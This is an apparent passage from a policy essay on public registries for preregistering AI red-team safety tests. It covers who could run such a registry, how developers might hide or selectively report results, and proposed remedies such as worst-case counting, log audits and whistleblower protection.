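An industry body could start checking preregistered test plans soonest, because companies already share safety practices through the Frontier Model Forum. Companies might also give an industry body plans that they wouldn't give a government. But they would be funding the body that had to criticize them publicly, and they could quietly agree to keep its rules loose.

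Outside evaluators have the necessary skills but depend on developers for access, and often for money or free computing. An evaluator that publicly lists a developer's missing tests might reasonably worry about being denied access to the next model. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes wider doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophes caused by AI.

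The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that giving evaluators access doesn't guarantee useful results.

An experiment with pollution inspections suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports much more truthful. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as just within the limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned some factories to a different system, in which auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors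 were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and that the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, and red-team results are harder to check than factory emissions. But a fund that all developers pay into, with checkers assigned at random, would remove the most obvious conflict of interest.

It is probably best to split the work among several bodies, as medicine does: the National Library of Medicine runs ClinicalTrials.gov, and the FDA enforces the law. An AI registry could be a small clerical office that numbers and dates entries and marks the overdue ones. Government institutes would hold the dangerous attachments, independent checkers would compare plans with cards, and a regulator would deal with developers that refuse to report.

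### Ways around a registry

A developer can run a test privately, register it if the model does well and say nothing if it does badly. With an automated attacker, this takes an evening. The simplest defence is to have an outsider supply fresh prompts after the developer files its plan. If a model with a 1% harm rate produced no harmful responses to 300 independent prompts by luck, it has a 5% chance of doing so again on another 300. Fresh prompts are much less useful if the developer has learned from its private tests which kinds of attack the model resists and registers only those. Outsiders can detect this selection only from the developer's records.

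A developer can also report selectively by registering many versions of the same test. It could register ten versions of the fraud test, with slightly different scenarios and graders, then feature the most favorable result in the body of the card and report all ten in an appendix. Most readers would see only that result, even though the developer had omitted nothing. The registry should therefore ask the developer to name one main test for each harm and model version before testing, just as a clinical trial names a primary outcome. Any summary of the results would have to present that test first.

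Vague plans are easier to catch when the developer files them than a year later. Staff at ClinicalTrials.gov review the quality of posted results. Staff at an AI registry could similarly refuse an entry that omits the number of attempts or the rule for deciding whether the model passed, though they couldn't judge whether the test was any good. If a vague phrase gets through, the checker should choose the reading least favourable to the developer, which would encourage clearer plans.

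Developers could also abandon a test that is going badly and blame a broken server or a contractor. The registry should accept such explanations, since some will be true, but require the partial results. Readers could then see whether the test stopped after 20 harmless campaigns or after five harmful ones.

### When registration discourages testing

The most worrying way to avoid bad results is to run fewer tests. Economists have long studied how people interpret silence from someone who may be hiding bad news, and a small example based on that work shows when registration would discourage testing further.

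Suppose ten developers each have a new model, and five of the models have a dangerous flaw. Nobody knows which five, but one test would reveal the flaw with certainty. Six developers run the test, and three of them find the flaw. Without a registry, the three with clean results publish them and the other seven developers stay silent. Readers can't tell the three that found a flaw from the four that never tested. The other two flawed models are among those four, so five of the seven silent developers have flawed models, and a reader should put the risk for each at 5/7, or 71%.

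If everyone who tests has to register first, readers can see which three developers tested and published nothing, and can infer that their models are flawed. For the four that never tested, the estimated risk falls to 50%, because readers can now tell an untested model from a failed one.

But registration also changes the developer's incentives. Without a registry, testing can help the developer but can't hurt it, because the developer can hide a bad result. A clean result lowers a reader's estimate of the risk from 71% to zero, and hiding a bad one leaves the estimate at 71%. With a registry, a bad result raises the estimate from 50% to 100%.

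Under mandatory registration, whether the developer tests its model depends on how customers and regulators treat untested models. If they accept any model with an estimated risk of up to 60%, they will accept this one untested, and a developer that cares only about selling it has nothing to gain from the test and may lose the sale. If they accept only models with an estimated risk below 20%, the developer can't sell the model without testing it, so it will test and register. Mandatory registration therefore works well where people demand evidence of safety, but can discourage testing where they don't.

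Real developers have other reasons to test. They want to find flaws before their customers do, and they may be liable for harm. Most would probably keep testing but do more of it unofficially.

In *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*, the economists Maximilian Kasy and Jann Spiess model an analyst who chooses which results to report and a decision-maker, such as a drug regulator, who can't check whether the analyst reported selectively. If the two have conflicting interests, the decision-maker can do better by letting the analyst commit to a plan before seeing the data. This also uses the analyst's expertise, since the analyst may know better which test will be informative. When the decision is whether a hypothesis passes a statistical test, the best rule is to assume the worst about anything the analyst leaves out.

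This rule would count the fraud test's four missing campaigns as harmful. The card's result would change from three harmful campaigns out of 76 to seven out of 80, and the model would fail. A developer with an innocent explanation could rerun the four campaigns. If the rule also covered whole tests, a registered test without a result would count as a failure. Honest developers would benefit because readers would have more reason to believe their clean results.

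### Making omissions harder

**A minimum set of tests** would most directly address the problem of developers testing less. A regulator could require at least one registered test for every harm in a developer's safety policy, and treat a missing test like a failed one. The regulator should specify the harm and the smallest failure rate that each test must reliably detect, but not the prompts. ISED warns that overly rigid standards can encourage gaming, and developers would soon train their models to pass a fixed list of prompts. A developer might also remove a harm from its policy to avoid the test, so the regulator would need its own list of harms.

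**A duty to declare all testing** would make it riskier for developers to omit tests. When a developer releases a model, a named executive should sign a statement that the developer has listed every covered test. Someone who has signed a list is more likely to ask whether it is complete. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, argued for individual accountability in medicine, along with audits and better data. Engineers run automated checks constantly, so the duty has to be narrow enough to follow. It could cover any scored test of a release candidate for a harm on the regulator's list. California's SB 53 already forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a false declaration might be illegal there.

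**Access to logs** lets an outsider test that declaration by checking a random sample of runs. Suppose 5% of a developer's covered test runs belong to tests that it never registered. An auditor who picks 50 covered runs at random from the computer logs and looks each one up in the registry has a 92% chance of finding at least one unregistered run (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). This takes far less work than comparing a whole system card with its plans, and a developer that knows it may be checked this way has a good reason to register everything. The check fails if the developer can decide which logs the auditor sees or can label a red-team run as something else, so the auditor should draw the sample from records of computer use that the safety team doesn't control.

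**Protection for staff** matters most when an omission leaves no clear trace in the logs but the people who ran the test know about it, as when an expert panel's scores never reach the card. SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger of that kind or a breach of the act, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Someone who knows only that the company left out a fraud test may not qualify, since the omission might not pose a catastrophic danger or breach the act. A registration law should protect anyone, including contractors, who reports an unregistered or missing test, and let them report it directly to the registry. The registry would then only have to ask the developer for the result.
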